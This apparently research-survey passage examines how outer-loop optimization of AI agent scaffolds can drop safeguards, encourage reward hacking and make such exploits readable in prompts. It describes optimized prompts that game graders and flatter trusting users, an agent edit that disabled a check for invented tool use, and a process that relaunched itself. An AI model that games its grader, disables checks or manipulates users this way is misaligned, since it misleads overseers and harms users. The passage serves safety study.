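Optimization loops often add checks. Shah and Kathrotia describe optimizers that repeatedly add steps to stop an agent from finishing before it has run the tests, reviewed its changes or confirmed that the required files exist. These steps are among the most reliable ways to raise scores, because agents often quit too early. In work they cite, short rules against things like editing unrelated files also improved results, more than step-by-step advice did.

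Whether optimization removes a check may depend on how the check affects the score. A test suite helps an agent produce correct code, so a loop would probably keep it. Asking for permission protects the user but may lower the score, because most benchmarks run without anyone to answer, and an agent that stops to ask may never finish the task. A loop could then select versions that ask less often, and the scaffold would also ask less often when used with real people. None of the experiments described here measures this, although it would be easy to count permission requests in each generation of a scaffold.

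Pruning code could also remove protections. RRSI, the system in the token ablation, prunes code that doesn't run, which helps keep a scaffold short. Shah and Kathrotia want safeguards, including tests that deliberately cause rare failures, to keep pruning from removing recovery code that runs only in those failures. The same risk applies to safety code. For example, a guard that stops an agent from deleting a customer's records would look useless on a benchmark with no customer records, so pruning could remove it.

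A written rule is easy to lose this way, and the model can ignore it even when it stays in the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia recommend code that blocks a forbidden tool call when the agent makes it.

### Being copied and acting to survive

The DGM archives only versions that can still edit code, and this rule, set by its designers, fully explains why its archive is full of agents with that ability. The archive also never deletes a version, so a version would gain nothing by protecting its place there. Copying alone could also explain the early faults that Wang and colleagues found in some final agents.

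In one run, The AI Scientist wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. This was probably a programming error, though it resembles an attempt to survive, and *The AI Scientist* does not report that the processes avoided shutdown. A process that keeps restarting can be hard to stop even if it has no aim, so developers need a way to shut down the whole environment from outside.

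Other scaffolds preserve their memory or working folder between steps. Shah and Kathrotia list this among the common discoveries of automated search. Almost any agent benefits from being able to continue an unfinished task, but this is ordinary bookkeeping and doesn't involve resisting anyone.

None of these scaffolds resisted being changed, but selection might favor something similar. In some loops most rewrites do harm, so a scaffold that edits itself cautiously may have better descendants than one that changes freely. Zhang and colleagues' *Hyperagents* describes an evolved meta agent that adjusts its plans to the number of rounds left, on the principle that early changes have more time to compound and late ones should be more conservative. A cautious scaffold still accepts changes that work.

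A test for resistance would need a change that the scaffold's meta agent could refuse or undo. An experimenter could remove a feature that helps an evolved scaffold survive, let the loop continue, and see how often the feature returns. As a control, the experimenter would also have to remove features that help the score equally but don't affect the scaffold's survival. If later versions restored both kinds equally often, the loop would only be recovering lost performance.

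### What fixed limits put out of reach

The simplest protection against compute-seeking is a budget that the scaffold can't edit. Shah and Kathrotia write the search as a constrained problem. A scaffold h should have the highest expected success rate, subject to

E[C] ≤ B,

where C is the number of tokens used on a task and B is the limit. It must also pass a validation check against the starting scaffold. Because the limit applies to the average, a scaffold could spend heavily on a few tasks and save on the rest. A separate cap on each task would prevent that.

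AIDE² sets a cap of this kind. *BOXBOX* (2026) gives agents four hours for a whole job, including any time they spend revising their own scaffolds. The median run spent 2.1% of its time on these revisions, though they took 13.8% of the model cost. Agents that could revise their scaffolds produced faster programs at lower model cost than agents with a frozen scaffold. Self-revision therefore need not crowd out the task, but the result doesn't show whether the agents would have taken more time if they could.

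Limiting the number of rounds is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent aware of its remaining compute could run an evolutionary search inside a single round of self-modification, trying many versions while the outer loop counts only one round. The loop also needs a cap on tokens, time or money within each round, enforced by a program that the agent can't reach.

When the selection rules are fixed, as Zhang and colleagues fixed them for the DGM, a version of the agent can't rewrite them to give itself more children. It can still become a parent more often by getting a higher score, even if it doesn't deserve that score.

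*L3M* (2026), which describes a scaffold for verifiable self-improvement, extends this separation to the evaluation criteria. An optimizer that can edit the evaluator or weaken the statement it is supposed to prove can succeed without improving the system. The paper therefore gives control of the specification and the criteria to someone other than the optimizer.

These limits apply while the loop is running. A scaffold that learned to use all of a small budget may use much more when a user gives it a larger one, and a loop that always tests under the same cap would not reveal this. Before release, developers could run the finished scaffold under several budgets and measure how much of each it uses, including on tasks it could have finished early.

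## Can people read what an optimized agent has been selected to do?

Developers can read a finished scaffold as well as test it. If the optimization loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, it has to store whatever it learns as text or code that people can read, such as a prompt, a tool or a memory file. If reading works well enough to reveal a cheat, a developer can delete it before release and keep the other improvements.

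One clear advantage of reading over testing is that it can catch behavior with a rare trigger. Suppose an agent misbehaves with one user in a thousand. A test with 300 randomly chosen users has only about a 26% chance of including such a user (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), but a rule that singles out such users is always in the prompt.

### Goals written in plain language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini built a broader safety argument on this openness. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they consider agents that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a memory. Such an agent acts much as a person with those beliefs and desires would. They argue that this eases three problems:

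- **Reward misspecification.** A designer who trains an agent through reward must express the aim as a number, which may leave something out. The designer of a language agent can write the aim in ordinary words.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** A trained agent may learn an aim that merely coincided with the right one during training. If the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent may have learned to run right. A language agent can simply have "collect the coin" in its memory.
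- **Uninterpretability.** Nobody can read a plan off a network's weights, but anyone can read a plan written in English.

The argument assumes that a person writes the goal and that the written goal explains what the agent does. An outer loop undermines the first assumption. The designer still writes the starting prompt, but the loop keeps or drops sentences based on the score, so the designer is again expressing the aim as a number. An agent can also learn a goal that only coincides with the intended one, as the simulated customer-service agent did when it learned to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

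Outer-loop optimization weakens the assumption that an agent's prompt explains its behavior, but the assumption may still hold. A person writes "check your sources" because of what it means, whereas an optimization loop keeps a sentence because the agent scored well with it in place, possibly for a reason unrelated to its meaning. This difference is smaller when a language model proposes the edits, since it usually writes each one to achieve something it can describe. Researchers can test how much of the difference remains by checking whether prompts that cause cheating also describe it.

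### Three tasks with a built-in exploit

Biddulph and Carroll ran this test in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). They used the prompt optimizer GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favors following the hint where there is one and answering correctly elsewhere.
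- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as the suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. Notes on past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The reward favors agreeing with the trusting users.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then to criticize its own chain. A language-model grader reads the criticism, so a model that admits a weak link can lose points.

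For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. They compared prompted and trained models that cheated at similar rates, checking whether the optimized prompts described the cheating and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it.

A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheating. The trained models mentioned it less consistently, and this pattern held on all three tasks. One sycophancy prompt sorted users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and listed signs of each, such as consulting a doctor for the skeptic and acting on advice without review for the believer. It told the model to debunk the skeptic's suspicion and validate the believer's. The trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that the user's idea was false, but they very rarely mentioned treating users differently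 according to their trust.

Biddulph and Carroll's choice of tasks favored the prompts. They picked tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it first, so the chain of thought was likely to be uninformative. They note that cheating in programming usually takes planning and is easier to detect in the reasoning. The checks also differed, since a prompt has to describe the exploit only once, while a trained model has to mention it in answer after answer. That difference reflects a real benefit of prompts, because one prompt applies to every input.

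Reading the prompts also helped in a setting with no built-in exploit of this kind. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) prints the prompts that GEPA wrote for teams of agents that could query a designated channel for information they couldn't see. With two Qwen models, the optimized prompts taught the agents to predict this information from visible features of the task, so they could succeed without querying. Neither the agents' input nor GEPA's feedback contained the hidden label. The prompts show how the agents could bypass the channel that the designers built, though this may be good problem-solving rather than cheating.

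### Deleting the exploit

A readable exploit can also be easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the descriptions of cheating from the optimized prompts, a step they call sanitization. In general, the flawed reward then fell, the reward for the intended task rose, and cheating became less frequent. In the sycophancy example, this removed the rule for sorting users and the instructions for believers. The remaining prompt told the model to say there was no scientific evidence for the suspicion and to suggest steps such as therapy.

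A developer who detects cheating in a model's reasoning cannot remove it from the weights as directly as from a prompt. But if the loop continues with the same grader after the prompt is sanitized, it will tend to restore the exploit, because the sanitized prompt scores lower. Sanitization therefore works best as a last step before release, or together with a repair to the grader. The original prompt can show developers what to fix. In Hinted MMLU, it points to hints they should strip from the data, and in Word Chain, to commentary they should hide from the grader.

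Long prompts are harder to inspect this way. Singhal and colleagues found that MIPROv2's text was 34% repetitive, compared with 1.4% for their own optimizer. Biddulph and Carroll wrote a procedure that automatically removes instructions that don't contribute to the reward, which leaves a reader with less to check. They did not combine it with sanitization in their experiments.

### What the text can leave out

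In a few cases, the sanitizing model removed the main description of the cheating but left text that still encouraged it. Some hints in the multiple-choice task were fake scripts that appeared to grade the model against a certain answer, and the leftover line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy that answer more often. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Worked examples of cheating can also encourage it without any explanation. Sanitized prompts with such remnants still caused less cheating than the originals.

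Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot these remnants. That seems likely for the line about the grading script. The list of jargon is harder to recognize, because it looks like a style guide to anyone who doesn't already know the exploit.

A prompt can also mention cheating without encouraging it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists several versions of an instruction for reinforcement learning. One asks the model to reward hack whenever it can, another warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so, and a neutral version describes the hacks as things language models have done in training and gives no instruction about them. A reader can easily tell the request from the warning, but can't reliably predict whether the neutral version will make a model cheat more or less.

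The most serious gap is that an optimized prompt may not mention exploits the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the model to judge each phrase critically, but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization. This already avoided the penalty, so adding the trick to the prompt would have gained little. The exploit appeared in the optimized prompt only after the researchers changed the instructions to demand as many objections to each phrase as possible.

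A loop favors an instruction only if the instruction raises the score. If a model already uses an exploit on 95% of tasks, a sentence describing the exploit can change its behavior on at most the other 5%, and the gain may be too small to distinguish from noise. So if a model already tends to cheat, a scaffold with no instructions to cheat is weak evidence about its behavior. Testers can check for this tendency before optimization by running the model with the starting scaffold on a task with a known flaw.

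On two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as the model trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because some strategies are hard to express in words, or because GEPA makes a few large changes while training makes many small ones. Showing GEPA sample answers from the trained model narrowed the gap, even when those answers left out the model's reasoning.

This shortfall doesn't make a scaffold harder to inspect, since a strategy that GEPA never found isn't in the prompt. It matters more to a developer who uses GEPA to look for flaws in a training task, because training may find exploits that GEPA misses. It also gives developers a reason to train the weights as well, which would put some of the learning back into a form that nobody can read.

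Biddulph and Carroll suggest closing the gap by training the optimizing model with reinforcement learning, which could make its prompts less readable. Some gradient-based search methods already find random-looking strings that steer a model. Biddulph and Carroll never saw an uninterpretable prompt from GEPA and don't expect one unless somebody trains the optimizer to write illegibly. But training the optimizer only on how well its prompts score would give it no incentive to write clearly.

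### A defect in plain sight

A reader can understand every word of a prompt and still misjudge its effect. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined a starting prompt supplied with GEPA for school math problems. The prompt told the model to fill in two fields, first the final answer and then the working. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, it wrote its answer before doing the reasoning that should have produced it.

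GEPA did not fix the order of the fields in any round. With the small model Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%, while a well-formed starting prompt gave about 85%. The model that diagnosed the failures attributed them to arithmetic, unclear instructions and a lack of step-by-step reasoning. No diagnosis from either Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o-mini identified the field order. This was a failure to improve the agent rather than a case of cheating, but a developer who relied on the diagnoses would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

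GEPA's history is also hard to interpret. It records each prompt's parent and score, but not what problem an edit was meant to solve or why the score changed. If two conflicting edits keep replacing each other, this is not marked in the history.

Liu and colleagues built an alternative, VISTA, which keeps such a record. One model proposes and labels several possible causes of failure, and another writes a separate prompt to address each one. The program tests these prompts on the same small batch. If the best prompt also holds up on the validation tasks, the program stores its label and gain. Starting from the same defective prompt, VISTA reached 87.57%.

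Some of that advantage probably came from the list of typical failure types that the researchers supplied, since GEPA had to identify causes without one. A gain also doesn't prove that a label is right, because a rewrite aimed at one cause may change several things. Still, a recorded hypothesis is more useful than a list of scores because a developer can test it.

Moving a prompt to another model can expose a defect that didn't show with the original model. A strong model may answer well despite the wrong field order, so the optimization loop gets no signal to correct it. A weaker model that follows the order literally then fails. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a fall from 84% to 14%. Rereading the prompt would not reveal the difference, because its wording hasn't changed.

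### Reading evolved code

Biddulph and Carroll expect scaffold code to be about as readable as optimized prompts, though they tested only prompts. Srikanth and colleagues, who developed AIDE², report more difficulty. They call the evolved agents complex and hard to interpret, and could not determine which components improve performance and which are leftovers from earlier steps that no longer do anything.

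They could still describe the final agent's parts in detail. On 70% of steps, the agent chooses among five strategies with a formula that favors those that have done well or had few tries. On the other 30%, it uses a different, random rule. Every five steps, it tries to improve its best solution so far using another strategy. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it adds up to three recent error messages to the prompt. Each rule is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from the code whether a 15% threshold works better than 10%, or whether the agent would do worse without that rule.

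The rule against choosing attempts with lucky scores looks like a safeguard, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it. It penalizes each of the top attempts by its distance from their median score, and a simple version shows why this has no effect. Suppose an attempt with score s gets the adjusted score

a = s − λ|s − m|,

where m is the median and λ is a penalty between 0 and 1. Above the median, a = (1 − λ)s + λm, which still rises with s. With λ = 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78 become 0.85, 0.80 and 0.77. The gap shrinks, but the lucky attempt still wins. A reader who relied on the rule's stated purpose would credit the agent with a protection it doesn't have.

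Finding out which parts matter takes experiments. The final agent contains seven accepted rewrites, so a simple study would compare it with seven versions that each lack one. Grading each of the eight agents ten times to average out noise would take 80 gradings, or more than six days at the pace of the original run (about 100 agents in eight days). Some rewrites could not be removed alone because later ones build on them, and the study would miss rewrites that help only in combination.

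The proposer's explanations save readers little of this work, because they need to be compared with the code. AIDE² described its patch to a broken scoring script as "a narrow, low-risk intervention", which seems fair. But the comment in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114 described what sounded like a harmless change of format, and that change disabled the check for invented tool use.

Code has an advantage over prompts because its direct effects don't depend on how a model interprets it. A line that replaces an accuracy with 1.0 always does that. But the reader still has to find the line and know what it breaks. For Agent 114, that meant knowing that a hidden check relied on the deleted markers. Automated readers can help with the search, though the model that audited the released runs missed about a quarter of the violations planted to test it.

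### What reading can settle

Reading a change is most reliable when the change acts directly through code or openly tells the model to cheat, and much less reliable when its effect depends on how the model responds to harmless-looking text.

| Change | What a careful reader can find | What takes a test |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to exploit the score | The exploit and what triggers it | How often the model follows it, and whether cheating stops after deletion |
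| Code that alters scores, logs or checks | The direct effect, if the reader knows how the check works | Whether the change affected any actual result |
| Stored answers or worked examples | The stored text | How far the score drops on new tasks |
| The order, tone or vocabulary of a prompt | That it changed | Whether it changes accuracy or encourages cheating |
| A new search rule or threshold | What the rule computes | Whether it helps, harms or does nothing |
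| Memories of harmless tasks, or extra attempts at an answer | Nothing alarming | Whether the agent now refuses fewer harmful requests |
| An exploit the model already uses | Possibly nothing | How often the model cheats with the original scaffold |

The problems in the row on memories and extra attempts are the hardest for a reader to spot. The notes that weakened Qwen3-Coder's refusals came from ordinary bug fixes, and the AFlow workflow that reduced refusals only generated three answers and chose the best. Even someone who read every line would have had little reason to suspect a safety problem.

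Reading is still useful before testing because it helps testers decide what to test. A tester who had read the sycophancy prompt would know to try the same question with a user who checks advice and one who doesn't. Without the prompt, a tester might never vary the user's history.

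## Does the loop, or the agent it builds, have a goal?

In outer-loop optimization, the model, the assembled agent, and the search process that builds the agent might each be goal-directed. They are easy to confuse because they operate together, but each can change while the others stay the same. *Context Engineering* (2026) treats the model as replaceable, since a company can swap it while the agent keeps its tools, memory and policies. An outer loop instead keeps the model and replaces what surrounds it.

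Which of the three has a goal also depends on the criteria for having one. Some accounts define having a goal by behavior alone, some by how that behavior would change in other circumstances, and one by the system's internal mechanisms.

### What counts as having a goal?

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing works as its designer intended, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system if its behavior can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" this way, and he holds that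 being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds for any such system, "whatever its innards".

Dennett excludes a lectern from this definition, even though it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, because attributing that desire to it predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He also denies that goals exist only in the mind of the observer. Anyone can adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. In his example, Martians who tracked every particle could predict a stockbroker's finger movements as he dialed in an order, but they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order.

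*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip in the opposite direction 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, it starts going left. It would also change direction if the ice made it slip 75% of the time. To separate the mouse's goal from its means, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position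 mattered only as a way to get cheese.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For a single choice d in situation s, the goal-based prediction is

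π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all the options d′, and β measures how competently the system pursues U. With n options,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. Suppose a mouse has two directions to choose from and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for two options. Random behavior gets zero, and so does any system measured against an outcome it cannot affect.

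*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can be optimized for a purpose without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself runs no search. When a search produces a system that runs its own search, the paper calls the outer search the base optimizer and the system it produces a mesa-optimizer, and their objectives can differ.

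In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that their definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. Selection tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, so a bad option wastes only the time spent on it. Control follows a single path, as a heat-seeking missile does, and every decision matters because the missile can't go back. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment by control, apparently without searching or storing an explicit target. A chess program uses both, selecting among imagined moves in order to control a real game. Demski offers the distinction as a rough grouping, without a formal definition.

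### Switching the score

A thought experiment shows where these accounts agree. Suppose the operator of the invented bug-fixing loop switches its selection score from tests passed, counting one set of tests per bug, to tests passed per dollar. Each attempt costs $1, or $1.10 with the tool that runs the project's tests.

| Version | Bugs fixed | Cost | Bugs fixed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 | $100 | 0.20 |
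| Retries once after each failure | 36 | $180 | 0.20 |
| Has the test-running tool | 26 | $110 | 0.24 |

Under the old score the loop keeps the version that retries, and under the new one it keeps the version with the tool.

The search process redirects itself, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent. A system passes only if the change reaches it in a form it can respond to. For example, if the archive still lists the retrying version at 36 while new versions score around 0.24, the loop will keep choosing the old version until somebody rescores it.

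The search also counts as goal-directed on the other accounts. It looks for versions with a high value of an explicit score, which makes it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense and a case of selection in Demski's. Someone who knew only the new score could predict that the agents would become cheaper without knowing which edits the proposer would write, much as one could predict the stockbroker's order without knowing his finger movements. MEG can also be calculated for the search. Suppose the operator switches back and forth between the scores, and noise limits the loop to picking the better of two versions 80% of the time. This has the same structure as the mouse's choice, so MEG is again 0.19.

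There is some evidence that loops redirect like this. In the TextGrad experiments described earlier, the optimizer used the same model and instructions in both cases, but it moved toward safer prompts when the score measured helpfulness and toward much less safe ones when the score measured harmfulness.

The frozen product does not adapt when the score changes, so a retrying version released before the switch goes on retrying. Suppose that each retry raises the old score and lowers the new one, as it would if the agent usually failed again on the same hard bugs. Over runs split evenly between the two scores, an agent that always retries makes the right choice half the time, so its MEG for the score in force is zero. A tester has to vary the score to see this, because MEG is as high for a reliably bad choice as for a reliably good one. In runs that all use the new score, the agent would reliably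 make the wrong choice and so have a high MEG.

The frozen agent may still have a goal, though, such as passing tests. An employee whose manager secretly changes the bonus formula also carries on as before, and that doesn't mean she has no aims. Measured against the number of tests passed, the agent that always retries gets the maximum MEG of 0.69. This is weak evidence of a goal, because a line of code that always triggers a retry would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues warn more generally that, with a flexible enough set of utility functions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation looks perfectly directed at its own actions. It would be stronger evidence if the agent retried only on bugs where another attempt was likely to help.

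Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally won't adapt once its weights stop changing. The frozen agent is more flexible because it contains a language model that reads its instructions and the output of its tools. It may economize if the new score appears in its prompt, or find another way if a command stops working. It can adapt to a change that shows up in its context as long as the scaffold leaves the model enough freedom to respond, which a hard-coded retry does not.

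**The self-rewriting agent** is harder to classify because it is both a product of the search and a proposer within it. While it fixes bugs for a user, it behaves like any frozen product. While it rewrites its own code, it may read the new scores and write a cheaper successor before selection has acted. Hyperagents can do this, since each meta agent sees the results of earlier versions. Their stored plans could also slow the change, because a memory file full of advice about passing more tests would keep influencing later versions until one of them revised it.

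An experimenter could test how much of the redirection comes from the agent by showing it the new score but accepting its rewrites at random. If its successors still became cheaper, the agent would be redirecting itself. If they became cheaper only when the loop also selected on the new score, most of the redirection would come from the search.

### Does being selected for a score mean aiming at it?

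Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for how well they pass on their genes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that most organisms aren't trying to do this or anything else. Plants, for example, follow rules that evolution has already filtered. Humans do pursue goals, but few people care how common their genes become, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy won't hold up under close scrutiny, but it is enough to show that the products of a selection process need not want what the process selects for.

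Selection responds to what a system does. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* applies this to AI, treating a "cognitive pattern" as selected when it gains influence over the AI's actions. Two patterns that produce the same actions should then be selected equally, even if they have different goals.

In the bug-fixing loop, a version might retry because of a line of code, because its prompt tells the model to keep going until the tests pass, or because its prompt describes the score and tells the model to maximize it. If all three fix 36 bugs, selecting by score doesn't favor any of them. They would behave differently if the operator changed the score and told each agent about the change. The hard-coded version would still retry, and the version told to keep going probably would too. Only the version told to maximize the score would have a clear reason to stop.

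A high score is especially weak evidence that an agent is aiming for the score when the score is easy to get. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They made the region one to four squares long and measured the best policy each time. MEG for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four. But when they measured MEG for whichever goal fit the behavior, it stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for only the nearest goal squares. The policy looked strongly directed at something narrower than the reward. An agent with a top score on a lenient grader could likewise be pursuing something narrower than the score.

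An outer loop differs from evolution in two relevant ways. Its proposer reads scores and can write "maximize the score" into a prompt, whereas mutations are random, so the loop is more likely to produce agents that aim at the score. The loop also starts with a model whose training has already shaped its choices, so the resulting agent may combine an aim from the scaffold with others from the model.

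AIDE² contains a mismatch of this kind by design, since its outer loop selects on private scores while its research agent works from public ones. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the private score is the base objective and the public score is close to a mesa-objective, although people supplied it, so the search didn't have to discover it. The final agent's reminder that private data will decide the result narrows the gap, but the agent still sees only the public score.

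### Is the loop only a tool?

A skeptic could accept that the search redirects itself and still say that the goal belongs to whoever chose the score. Kenton and colleagues' discussion of thermostats gives this view some support. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The skeptic can treat the loop as the thermostat and the operator as its designer.

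The skeptic is right that the loop's goal comes from a person, who picked the score. The loop doesn't pick another score or resist when the person changes it. By demanding standards, the loop would not count as having intentions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical work on intent, that rates a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The loop keeps a stable goal throughout its run, but any foresight comes from the proposer. The test defines volition as proactive behavior, which is hard to find in a program that runs only when somebody starts it.

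Unlike a thermostat, which needs a designer to notice that the heater has changed, the loop adapts to changes its operator doesn't know about. For example, if the company that supplies the model triples its price for long prompts, a loop that selects on tests passed per dollar will start to favor shorter prompts, as long as it records the new costs.

The operator's wishes can also be a poor guide to what the loop will do. In the invented example, nobody wanted the settings file that skipped slow tests, but the loop kept it because the score went up. Someone who treated the loop as pursuing the score would have predicted this, while someone who treated it as an extension of its operator would have expected it to reject the file. On Dennett's test, that favors attributing to the loop an aim of its own, though only a narrow one. Calling the loop a tool identifies the operator as responsible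 for it, which remains true even if the loop has its own aim.

A skeptic could object that these verdicts depend on how the analyst describes the system. Kenton and colleagues agree that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that the causal test can give different answers for essentially the same model, depending on whether the analyst lists the rules of the environment as separate variables. An analyst who treated the score as fixed would have nothing to change in the test and might miss the loop's agency. MEG avoids that problem but depends just as heavily on which outcomes the analyst chooses. Analysts should therefore state which system and which outcome a claim about goals covers.

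### What a test of the model can predict

Tests of a model are less informative about a system when the search redirects the system's behavior than when the model's choices determine it. Even if a model had no tendency to reduce cost, a loop that selects for low cost would still steer the agents built around that model toward cheaper methods.

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows how examining a system's parts separately can mislead. Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two components. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Yet the system as a whole does, because the actor uses the critic's predictions to seek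 the most reward. A simpler diagram that treats the pair as one agent makes this clear.

An outer loop may divide the work in a similar way. The model tries to follow its instructions, the proposer tries to write useful changes, and the selection rule keeps whatever scores best. The whole system can move toward the grader's flaws, and move again when the operator repairs one, even if none of these parts aims to exploit the grader. Actor-critic systems are only an analogy here, because both of their parts learn, while the loop does not change the model's weights.

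A test also cannot show that a model aims at an outcome it has no way to affect in that test, and MEG is zero for any such outcome. A model that answers questions without tools will score zero for controlling files, spending money or staying in operation, but the same model in a scaffold may not. Measuring MEG on the text the model produces doesn't solve this, because almost any consistent model will look as if it aims to produce the text it does.

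A model that follows instructions will pursue whatever goal the scaffold supplies. MacDermott and colleagues note that a measure of goal-directedness must include the instruction among its variables to capture this. If results are averaged over many instructions with different goals, an obedient model can appear to have no goal. A more useful test checks how strongly the model pursues a goal it is given and which goals it refuses. A developer could then combine those results with the goals written in the finished scaffold.

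Even so, the prediction may fail in new situations. MEG describes a system only under the test conditions, and two nearly identical policies can get very different MEG values if their first moves lead them to different places. A scaffold can easily change an agent's first move. *Grokking the intentional stance* argues that predicting a system in unfamiliar conditions requires further assumptions about its internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system can also behave well in order to achieve a bad aim.

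If the search stops before release, developers can test the finished agent and repeat the tests whenever they change its model or scaffold. If the agent keeps rewriting itself while it serves users, selection starts to resemble control in Demski's sense, because a bad version does real damage before the loop discards it. Developers then learn little about later versions by testing the current one. They would have to test the loop itself, for instance by changing prices or planting a flaw in a copy of the grader and watching how the next versions change.
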